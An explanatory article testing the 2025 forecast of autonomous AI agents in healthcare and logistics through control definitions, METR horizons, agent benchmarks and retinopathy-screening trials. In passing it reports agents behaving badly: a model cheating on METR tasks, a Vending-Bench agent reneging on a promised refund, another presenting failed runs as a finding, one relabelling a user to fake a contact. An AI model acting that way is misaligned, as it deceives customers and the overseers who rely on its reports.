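# The prediction that AI would act autonomously in healthcare and logistics by 2025

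## What was predicted for 2025, and what autonomy means

At the start of 2025, several AI companies, consultancies and market analysts predicted that AI would soon move from answering questions to carrying out work on its own. They were describing AI agents, which are programs that connect a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to other software so that the program can take actions such as placing an order. Forecasters expected agents to work with little or no human involvement in industries including healthcare and logistics.

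A widely quoted version came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In "Reflections", a blog post from the first week of January, Altman (2025) wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, went a little further at Davos, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders. According to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), Weil expected ChatGPT to go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", and said there was "no question" it would. His examples were filling out forms and booking a table at a restaurant.

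Both statements are weaker than the headlines suggested. Altman wrote "may" and "first", and didn't specify how closely people would have to supervise the agents. A month later, in the post "Three Observations", he imagined a software-engineering agent that could eventually handle tasks of up to a couple of days but would still need "lots of human supervision and direction". He also predicted there that people would spend 2025 mostly as they had spent 2024. Looking back in January 2026, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport took Altman to mean that a manager would hand projects to an agent as to an employee. That is a fair reading, but an agent that asked permission before every step could also have satisfied Altman's original sentence.

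Others made the prediction without hedging. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, wrote in Time that agents do not wait for human input but "take action independently". For healthcare, Steven Webb, a technology chief at the consultancy Capgemini, predicted in TechInformed that agents would schedule appointments, monitor vital signs and administer medication. *Agentic AI In Healthcare*, from the analyst firm Forrester, dealt mostly with administrative work, such as a program that reads insurers' refusals to pay, works out the reason for each and, without human help, sends it to the right queue, where a member of staff presumably picks it up. For logistics, the software vendor Atera wrote that agents could "remove the human intervention step" by rerouting shipments, telling customers and changing schedules. Several of these predictions came from people selling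 agents or advice about agents, and Atera's text is marketing. Still, together they amount to a testable claim that by 2025 AI would decide and act in healthcare and logistics without a person approving each action.

Naming the two industries together makes practical sense. Hospitals and freight companies both repeat small decisions thousands of times, such as whether a patient may have another three months of tablets or which truck should take which load. Both work through the night and say they cannot find enough staff. Software that took over even the routine half of those decisions would free a great deal of paid staff time.

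Healthcare and logistics differ in what happens after someone makes a decision. In medicine, the law reserves many decisions, such as prescribing, for licensed people. Carrying out a decision often only means recording or sending information, such as a diagnosis in a record or an order to a pharmacy, so software can do it without a robot. If the decision is wrong, the harm falls on a patient and may take weeks to show. Part of logistics is similar office work, where a bad booking wastes money and time. But freight also has to move through public space, where a loaded truck can kill a bystander within seconds of a wrong decision. Altman treated physical work separately, writing in June 2025 that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027.

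Speed also limits the kinds of human control that are possible. A doctor can check a prescription before it goes out, but nobody can approve each movement of a steering wheel. AI can therefore be introduced in medicine with human approval at every step, and the approvals can be removed later. Driving software has to act without such approval from the first kilometre, whether or not somebody is watching.

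### Assistants, agents and autonomous operation

Writers in early 2025 agreed that agents were more than chatbots but disagreed about what set them apart. Baker (2025), in *Automation, Autonomy and Accountability, Agentic AI in 2025*, defined agents by their ability to pursue goals with minimal human intervention. Deloitte similarly contrasted chatbots that converse with agents that break a job into steps and finish it with little supervision. In *AI agents in 2025*, written for IBM, Belcic and Stryker distinguished agents by the instructions they need. An assistant needs a prompt for each response, whereas an agent takes a high-level task and works out how to complete it. Maryam Ashoori, one of the IBM specialists they interviewed, added that most products then sold as agents were language models with "rudimentary planning and tool-calling", meaning that the model could split up a task and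 call on other programs.

These definitions don't help much with checking a forecast, because "minimal" has no measure and a product can count as an agent under one definition but not another. It is easier to ask when a system's output takes effect and who has to act before it does.

Here, an assistant is an AI system whose output takes effect only when a person acts on it or approves it. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as sending an order, as well as produce text. An AI system operates autonomously when its actions take effect without a person approving each one first.

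Software is called an agent because of what it can do, but whether it operates autonomously depends on what its owner allows it to do. If a clinic's agent can send prescriptions to pharmacies but must wait for a doctor's signature, it is working as an assistant for that task. If the clinic later removes the signature requirement, the same program operates autonomously. Autonomous operation does not require a language model. A driverless truck operates autonomously, and so would a much simpler program that adjusted a drug dose by a fixed formula.

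Every such system also has an operating domain, meaning the routes, weather, patients, drugs or tasks within which it may act alone. One autonomous system might cover a single motorway in dry weather, while another covers a country.

### One prescription under four kinds of control

People can still have control over an autonomous system, since they can step in at moments other than just before it acts. Prescription renewal, a task on which companies have run pilots in Utah, shows the differences. In a hypothetical case, a patient who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for years asks the clinic's app for more. Last month a hospital specialist also put the patient on spironolactone, which, combined with lisinopril, can raise potassium in the blood enough to disturb the heartbeat. The clinic's AI system misses the new drug and classifies the renewal as routine.

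Under prior approval, which people in the field often call having a "human in the loop", a person checks every action before it takes effect. The software prepares the renewal, and a doctor reads it alongside the patient's record before signing. Nothing goes to the pharmacy until then. If the doctor spots the spironolactone, the mistake leads only to a rejected draft and perhaps a blood test. If the doctor signs without looking, the patient gets the tablets on the doctor's authority even though nobody has checked the renewal. Waiting for approval also causes delays, so a request that arrives on Friday evening may not be handled until Monday.

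Live supervision, or a "human on the loop", means that a person watches the system act and can intervene. Here the software sends the order itself while a pharmacist follows the outgoing renewals on a screen and can cancel any of them. The pharmacist has to be watching and notice the problem before the patient collects the tablets. Some designs delay each order by, say, thirty minutes so that somebody can stop it. The delay gives the pharmacist a better chance, but an order that nobody looks at still goes through, so the system is operating autonomously with a human veto.

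With review afterwards, a person checks all or some of the actions after they have taken effect. A doctor might check the week's renewals every Monday morning. By then a patient may have taken both drugs for several days, and the doctor has to phone them and arrange an urgent blood test. Checking only a sample protects each patient less, but it is still likely to reveal a fault that affects many of them. If the doctor reads one renewal in twenty, chosen at random, the review will miss nineteen out of twenty isolated mistakes. But if the same fault spoils a hundred renewals, the chance that the sample misses all of them is only about 0.6 per cent.

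With escalation, by contrast, the system hands a case to a person when its rules or its level of uncertainty require it. The clinic could have a rule that sends a renewal request to a doctor if the patient has started a new drug since the last renewal, in which case a doctor would decide this patient's request. The weakness is that the rule depends on the same information as the decision. If the hospital's letter never reached the clinic's records, the software has no record of the new drug and issues the renewal without alerting anyone.

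A real service will usually combine these, for instance by escalating the hard cases and reviewing a weekly sample of the rest. It is autonomous because at least some renewals reach the pharmacy before anyone has approved them.

### The official scales for vehicles and medicine

Engineers and doctors have each drawn up a scale for such arrangements. The one for driving comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *J3016* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the work. The work includes everything a driver does in real time (steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it) but not choosing the destination.

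At Level 0 the person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At both levels the driver must keep watching the road and correct the system when necessary. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on, but a Level 3 system still needs a person to take over when it signals. A Level 4 system drives within its operating domain without relying on anyone to step in, and if something fails it brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of the same text, gives the example of a driverless vehicle in a city centre that develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and summons help. A Level 5 system can do the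 same without limits on where and when it drives.

A driverless truck can get human help from a distance and still count as Level 4. If it stops before an object in its lane, a person elsewhere can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the truck to continue. SAE International classes this as remote assistance, and the truck stays at Level 4 because the system still does the driving. If the person steers or brakes from afar, that is remote driving, which is not automation. A level also means little without its operating domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that can drive on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

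The American Medical Association uses a scale for medical software when it writes the codes for medical services and procedures in the United States. The 2025 edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* has three classes. Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing it. Augmentative software analyses or measures data, for example by estimating how well blood flows through the arteries of the heart. Both need a doctor or another qualified professional to interpret the result. Autonomous software reaches a clinical conclusion without a doctor taking part. The code book's example is retinal imaging, where software examines photographs of the back of the eye.

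The AMA further divides the autonomous class into three levels. At Level I, the software offers a diagnosis or a course of action, which a doctor must put into effect. At Level II, it starts the action but gives the doctor a chance to override it. At Level III, it starts the action, and the doctor must take the initiative to contest it. The 2025 wording left Level II rather vague, because a doctor might or might not have to act before anything happened. The AMA revised the text in May 2026, and the current version, AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, requires Level II software to leave a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. The revision also states that doctors should oversee and review what Level III software does.

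The scales line up roughly as follows, using the 2026 wording for the AMA's Level II and Level III.

| What the person does | Form of control | SAE driving level | AMA class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work, with information or warnings from software | None needed; the software is an assistant | 0 | Assistive and augmentative |
| Accepts or rejects each recommendation | Prior approval | No equivalent | Autonomous, Level I |
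| Can veto each action before it happens | Live supervision with a pause | No equivalent | Autonomous, Level II |
| Watches all the time and corrects | Live supervision | 1 and 2 | No equivalent |
| Takes over when the system asks | Escalation | 3 | No equivalent |
| Reviews results over time and can intervene | Review afterwards | No equivalent | Autonomous, Level III |
| Need not watch or take over | None required during the drive; remote assistance possible | 4 and 5 | No equivalent |

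The gaps in the table come largely from the difference in speed. The AMA draws its finest distinctions in the moments before an action, when a driver would have no time to do anything. SAE's finest distinctions concern a person who is present throughout, and few doctors are. The AMA's Level III is closest to SAE's Level 4, but it doesn't require software to fail safely or specify an operating domain, so software at Level III might handle one drug or a hundred.

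The word "autonomous" can mislead, since a press release about "autonomous AI" may describe anything from a suggestion on a doctor's screen to a vehicle with nobody in the cab. The AMA applies the word to Level I software, which is an assistant by the definitions above because its advice has no effect until a doctor accepts it. SAE's engineers avoid the word. In SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), one of them explained that J3016 had discouraged the term from the start. They object that it once meant a system that decides for itself and depends on nobody, and that using it loosely hides whether a vehicle relies on outside help.

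Neither scale gives a system legal permission to operate. SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal. They record the role the designer intended, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver. The AMA's classes are for wording billing codes, and a company could build a Level III prescribing system that no state would let it use.

### Four tests and a cut-off date

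With the terms fixed, the strong form of the prediction comes down to four questions about any system that somebody offers as proof.

1. Does the action take effect without prior approval? A program that drafts a thousand renewals an hour for a doctor to sign fails, however good the drafts are. Remote assistance, a veto or a check the following week does not disqualify a system.
2. Are the patients or the freight real? Simulated patients and test loads can show what software is able to do, but nobody has yet trusted it with anything.
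3. Is it a regular service? A demonstration happens on a day, and often a route, that the company chose. A regular service has to cope with whatever turns up.
4. What share of the industry's work does it cover?

The last question is the hardest to answer and probably the most important, because the answer to the first three was already yes before 2025 began. The airport shuttles had carried passengers on regular schedules for decades, and the AMA already had a code for autonomous retinal imaging. If one working example were enough, the prediction would already have been true when it was made. Altman's phrase about changing the output of companies suggests something larger, though he gave no figure.

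The share of all renewals, scans or freight kilometres that a system handles alone is a better measure than the number of products. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* gives 43 codes accepted under its scale, up from one in 2021, but that total combines all three classes, includes codes for years up to 2028, and leaves out how often doctors use them. Where nobody publishes the share handled alone, the number of patients or trips at least gives a sense of scale.

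Taken literally, "by 2025" means before the year starts, but some of the press used the phrase when 2025 had already begun. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported on 7 January 2025 that agents would join the workforce "by 2025". On the same day, HR Grapevine's *We could be working alongside virtual employees by the end of 2025* (2025) put the deadline at the end of the year, which matches Altman's own words, "in 2025". The fair deadline is therefore 31 December 2025. A service that began carrying freight or treating patients without prior approval in 2026 missed that deadline, and is evidence that the forecasters predicted a real development too early, in some cases by months.

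## What agents could do alone in benchmarks and simulations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the results. Benchmarks involve no real patients or freight, so a score cannot show whether the prediction came true, but it does show whether the software was good enough for anyone to consider trying it.

An agent working alone needs abilities that answering questions does not require. Suppose a refrigerated lorry full of vaccines breaks down at two in the morning, and a freight company's agent has to deal with it. The agent must plan the steps in order: find out how long the load will stay cold, book another refrigerated lorry, and only then cancel the first. It has to use its tools correctly, entering the right booking number and temperature in another company's form. If that company's website freezes halfway through, the agent needs to check whether the booking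 went through before trying again, since a second attempt might hire two lorries. If no refrigerated lorry is free, it should stop and wake a dispatcher. It also has to do all this consistently from one breakdown to the next. When the software is only an assistant, staff make up for whichever of these abilities is weak.

### How METR measures the length of task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It is the length of task that an agent can complete at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The agent is usually several times faster.

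METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from distorting the result. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. The agent then attempts each task six times while software marks the outcome, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

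p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
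| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Most of these figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Opus 4.5 figure, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, was the highest that METR had published by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 was already on sale by then, but METR did not add its result until February. The last row is less certain because it comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites a report in The Information. METR also enlarged its set of tasks twice in 2026, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

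Even so, the horizon grew about ninefold between o1, which came out just before Altman's post, and GPT-5.2 a year later, doubling slightly faster than every four months. METR (2026) revised the test in January and cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. According to Faisal, the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026.

Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The two published horizons fix the curve in the formula above. On that curve, Opus 4.5 would reach 90 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes, and 99 per cent only on tasks that take about seven seconds. The seven-second figure isn't a credible measurement, because a handful of faulty tasks is enough to drag down that end of the curve. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon for this reason, and because measuring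 one would require many more very short tasks.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued that a graph built on 50 per cent success "does not address reliable performance", and pointed to the missing data at 95 and 99 per cent. METR expects the horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 per cent lines have risen together. Both can be right. A parallel trend means that high reliability will come eventually, but a hospital deciding whether to remove a doctor's signature needs to know how reliable the agent is today. Task length probably matters less to that hospital than how often the agent gets short tasks wrong, because renewing a prescription takes a doctor only a few minutes, well inside a five-hour horizon.

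METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. Its range of uncertainty for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 11-hour figure seems the right one to use for unsupervised work, since a company that lets an agent act alone wants the work done and won't be there to notice cheating.

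METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but the models were weaker where the work called for judgement. In one task, the models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

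### From benchmark tasks to a company's own work

METR warns against reading the time horizon as a measure of agents' ability to do jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs depend on other people and on knowing what has happened recently. METR likens its task times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knows the project would be quicker. In its earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores were substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically.

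OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' real tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a model training run, but only 35 per cent of the time at launching one.

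In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used these figures and similar ones from Google to estimate an 80 per cent horizon on real work. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is about 33 times shorter than the one he extrapolated from benchmark scores. Some of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster than the people METR times. A tenth of a working week is about four hours, roughly the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time. Benchmark results and real work may therefore agree fairly well at a 50 per cent success rate, but they don't at 80 per cent, which is closer to what unsupervised work requires.

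### Reliability over many steps and many runs

Small error rates compound in jobs with many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the steps fail independently, it will complete a twenty-step job 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). At 95 per cent per step, the figure falls to 36 per cent. To complete 99 jobs out of 100, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95 per cent of the time, or make about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

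The same calculation applies to repeated jobs. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of runs will succeed in eight runs in a row only 43 per cent of the time, and a busy clinic could process eight prescription renewals before mid-morning.

These calculations simplify by assuming that failures are independent and never repaired. Agents can notice an error message, or reread what they have entered, and try again. If the agent with 95 per cent accuracy fixes half its mistakes, its chance of completing twenty steps rises from 36 to 60 per cent. If it fixes nine in ten, the chance is about 90 per cent. Much of the value of a better model may come from these repairs. But a mistake can also affect later steps. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record at the second step may complete the remaining eighteen correctly but for the wrong patient.

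Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent either, so multiplying an agent's single-run success rates can badly misestimate how often it will succeed every time. Yao and colleagues built a benchmark called tau-bench in 2024 to test customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. The agent has a written policy and access to a database of orders, and talks to a customer played by another language model. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed about 61 per cent of the shop's tasks on a single attempt. If attempts had been independent and each had that chance of success, it would have passed eight times in a row on only 2 per cent of tasks, but it did so on just under 25 per cent.

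This is because a given agent succeeds at some tasks every time and fails at others every time. METR found the same with GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A company that can tell in advance which cases the agent will fail can send them to a person. Otherwise, the agent will keep making bad decisions about the same kinds of patient or shipment, and running it again won't help.

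Scores on such tests have improved a lot. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, given a single attempt at each task in a successor to tau-bench, scored 98.7 per cent on customer service for a telephone company and 82 per cent for a shop. Results on repeated runs are still lower and less common. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives a November 2026 result for AA-AnalystAgent, a test with questions about real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5 per cent of the questions. If all the questions were equally hard, it would have been right about 91 per cent of the time on each attempt.

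### Medical records, office work and a simulated shop

The most direct healthcare test available in 2025 was MedAgentBench, by Jiang, Black and colleagues at Stanford. It simulated a hospital record system with 100 realistic patient profiles containing more than 700,000 entries, and doctors wrote 300 tasks for it. In a typical task, the agent had to look up a patient's latest magnesium level and, if it was low, order a replacement dose according to a given rule. Agents had to send requests in the format real record systems use.

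The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70 per cent of the tasks. It completed 85 per cent of those that only required finding information, but 54 per cent of those that required changing the record or placing an order. Only tasks of the second kind test whether the software can act, so the overall score overstated its ability to act. A later Stanford project, MedAgentBench v2, raised the overall score above 90 per cent with a newer model and, just as importantly, better instructions and tools. A hospital with different forms and rules would have to redo much of the work on instructions and tools before it could expect the same score.

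Office work looked harder for agents. In TheAgentCompany, Xu and colleagues simulated a small software firm with its own website, shared files and chat system, and used language models to play the other employees. The 175 tasks covered programming, administration, finance and personnel. The best agent completed 24 per cent in the first results, at the end of 2024, and about 30 per cent in the 2025 version of the study. When one agent could not find the colleague it needed to ask on the chat system, it gave another user that colleague's name. A person reading the log would quickly spot this, but if nobody checked, the message would go to the wrong employee.

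By late 2026, models had become much better at using ordinary software. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer through its screen, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took nearly twice as long. Models still had difficulty with business procedures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 41.4 per cent. These tests are newer and harder than the 2025 ones, so the scores can't be compared directly, but they leave little doubt that the best models still failed at a good deal of routine office work a year after the deadline.

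Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, is the closest to logistics in this group. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, waits for deliveries, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Each task is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them coherently for months of simulated time, which takes thousands of messages.

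Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, against $844 for a single human player. But its worst run finished with $476, less than it started with, and every model failed in some runs. The agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run Claude decided that the business had failed and closed it. When the daily fee kept coming out of the account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. These failures had no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

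Later models were steadier. In November 2025 Andon Labs replaced the test with Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and also starts at $500. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Told to do whatever it took to maximise the final balance, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. This helps a score that counts only money, but a real shop would eventually lose the customer. A higher balance is therefore not straightforward evidence that an agent is ready to trade alone.

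### Epoch AI's test with its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried to avoid artificial tasks by testing models on its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met every requirement.

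The agents' mistakes were the kind that matter when nobody checks the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read, after being shown many examples of Epoch's style. Both pieces of work looked finished, and only someone who knew the subject could see what was wrong with them.

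Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A top benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

Epoch's standard is demanding, and research writing is very different from booking lorries. Many routine jobs in healthcare and logistics are more like the coding and data analysis at which the models did better. Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Narrow tasks with a checkable result seem likely to reach the threshold first in other workplaces too.

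### What benchmarks leave out

Mistakes in a benchmark have no real consequences. When an agent bankrupts its simulated vending business, the researchers start again with another $500. Pass-or-fail marking also gives a zero for both a forgotten reminder and a tenfold overdose, so two agents with equal scores could do very different amounts of harm. Clinical studies, the next kind of evidence, at least measure decisions by how they would affect patients.

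Benchmark tasks also tend to contain the information needed to solve them. In practice, a hospital's letter may never reach the clinic, as in the earlier case of the missing spironolactone, or a warehouse may list stock that somebody damaged last week. The agent then has to suspect that a record is missing something even though it looks complete.

The people in most simulations are honest, if sometimes confused. A real prescribing service will also have to deal with patients who invent symptoms to get opioids, and an AI agent arranging freight will have to deal with thieves who pose as haulage companies to steal the load. Attackers can also hide instructions in the emails and documents an agent reads, hoping it will follow them.

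A benchmark of a few hundred tasks can miss rare faults. By the usual statistical rule for a test with no failures, an agent that passed all 300 of a benchmark's tasks could still have a true error rate of about 1 per cent. A fault that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 3 per cent chance of appearing among 300 cases, but it would occur about a hundred times in a health service that renewed a million prescriptions.

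## Clinical studies of AI that decides without a doctor

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, was the first AI system that American regulators allowed to make a diagnosis by itself. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage can cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the disease early. In the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. The company IDx built the software for the ordinary clinics these patients already visit.

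A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye and submits them to the software. One algorithm checks that the pictures are in focus, properly lit and aimed at the right part of the retina. If they aren't, the staff member tries again, and after three failures widens the patient's pupils with eye drops. Separate detectors then search the photographs for kinds of damage such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings into one answer within seconds. *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a bulletin from the American College of Physicians, lists two possible results. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the patient should repeat the test in 12 months. The result goes straight into the health record without a specialist interpreting the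 pictures, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

The software's autonomy matters most when it clears a patient, because that patient goes home for a year and no doctor has to look at the photographs. A patient whom it refers will see a specialist, who can correct a false alarm.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten American primary-care practices. The staff who took the pictures for the software had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and scans of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's answer, and the trial compared that answer with the majority grade. IDx paid for the trial and employed some of the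 researchers, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After the planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) was 87.2 per cent, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7 per cent. Most of the people it missed had milder cases, and it detected all 16 people with the most advanced form. Partly because of these results, the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised the software in April 2018 for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

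The software, working alone, had a sensitivity of 87 per cent. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye detected only 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same grading standard. Those doctors examined other patients, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that doctors miss cases too and that the software shouldn't be judged against perfect detection.

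### How many patients the software would miss

Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 100 of them have the disease. A sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent would give these results.

| | Referred | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| Total | 168 | 832 | 1,000 |

Of the 832 people the software cleared, 819 don't have the disease, so 98.4 per cent of the clearances are correct. That figure makes the software look slightly better than it is, because clearing everybody without examining them would be correct 90 per cent of the time. Nearly half the referrals are unnecessary.

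The 98.4 per cent also depends on how common the disease is. If 240 of the 1,000 people had it, roughly the proportion in the IDx trial, the same software would miss 31 of them and only about 96 per cent of its clearances would be correct. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports trial results for AEYE-DS, a newer competitor that needs only one photograph of each eye. In the largest of the three trials, 12.3 per cent of patients had the disease, sensitivity was 93 per cent and specificity was 91 per cent. Of the patients the software cleared, 98.9 per cent did not have the disease, and 60 per cent of those it referred did. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

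The 81 people referred unnecessarily lose only an afternoon, but the 13 whose damage the software missed may go untreated for a year. Their next test might find the damage, though the software could well miss it again for the same reason.

The software can also miss diseases it doesn't test for. In the IDx trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software flagged five of them for retinopathy and didn't flag the other six, though an eye specialist examining those six would probably have noticed the sign. A patient could easily take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy, when it means only that the software found no retinopathy.

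### What changes when clinics act on the result

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to the AI test during a diabetes appointment or to a referral for an ordinary eye examination. All 81 people in the AI group had the test. Only 22 per cent of the other group saw an eye specialist within six months, even though staff had explained why the examination mattered.

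The comparison favours the AI group, since its members were already on site. A fairer measure is the share of patients flagged by the software who went on to see a specialist, which was 16 of 25, or 64 per cent. But a retina specialist's review of the photographs put the software's specificity at only 78.9 per cent, which implies that about 15 of the 25 were false alarms. The FDA hadn't cleared the software for patients this young.

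It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from the AI. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues pooled six studies in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026) and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a follow-up appointment after AI screening as under the usual arrangements. They rate this as low-certainty evidence because the studies varied widely and, in several, patients also received reminders, phone calls or advice. One trial, in Rwanda, came close to isolating the effect of speed. The software screened everyone, and the researchers randomly assigned patients who needed a referral to receive their result either immediately or three to five days later, after a person had graded the pictures. Attendance was 51.5 per cent with the immediate result and 39.6 per cent with the delayed one. A human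 grader in the clinic could presumably raise attendance as much by giving immediate results, but most clinics don't have one.

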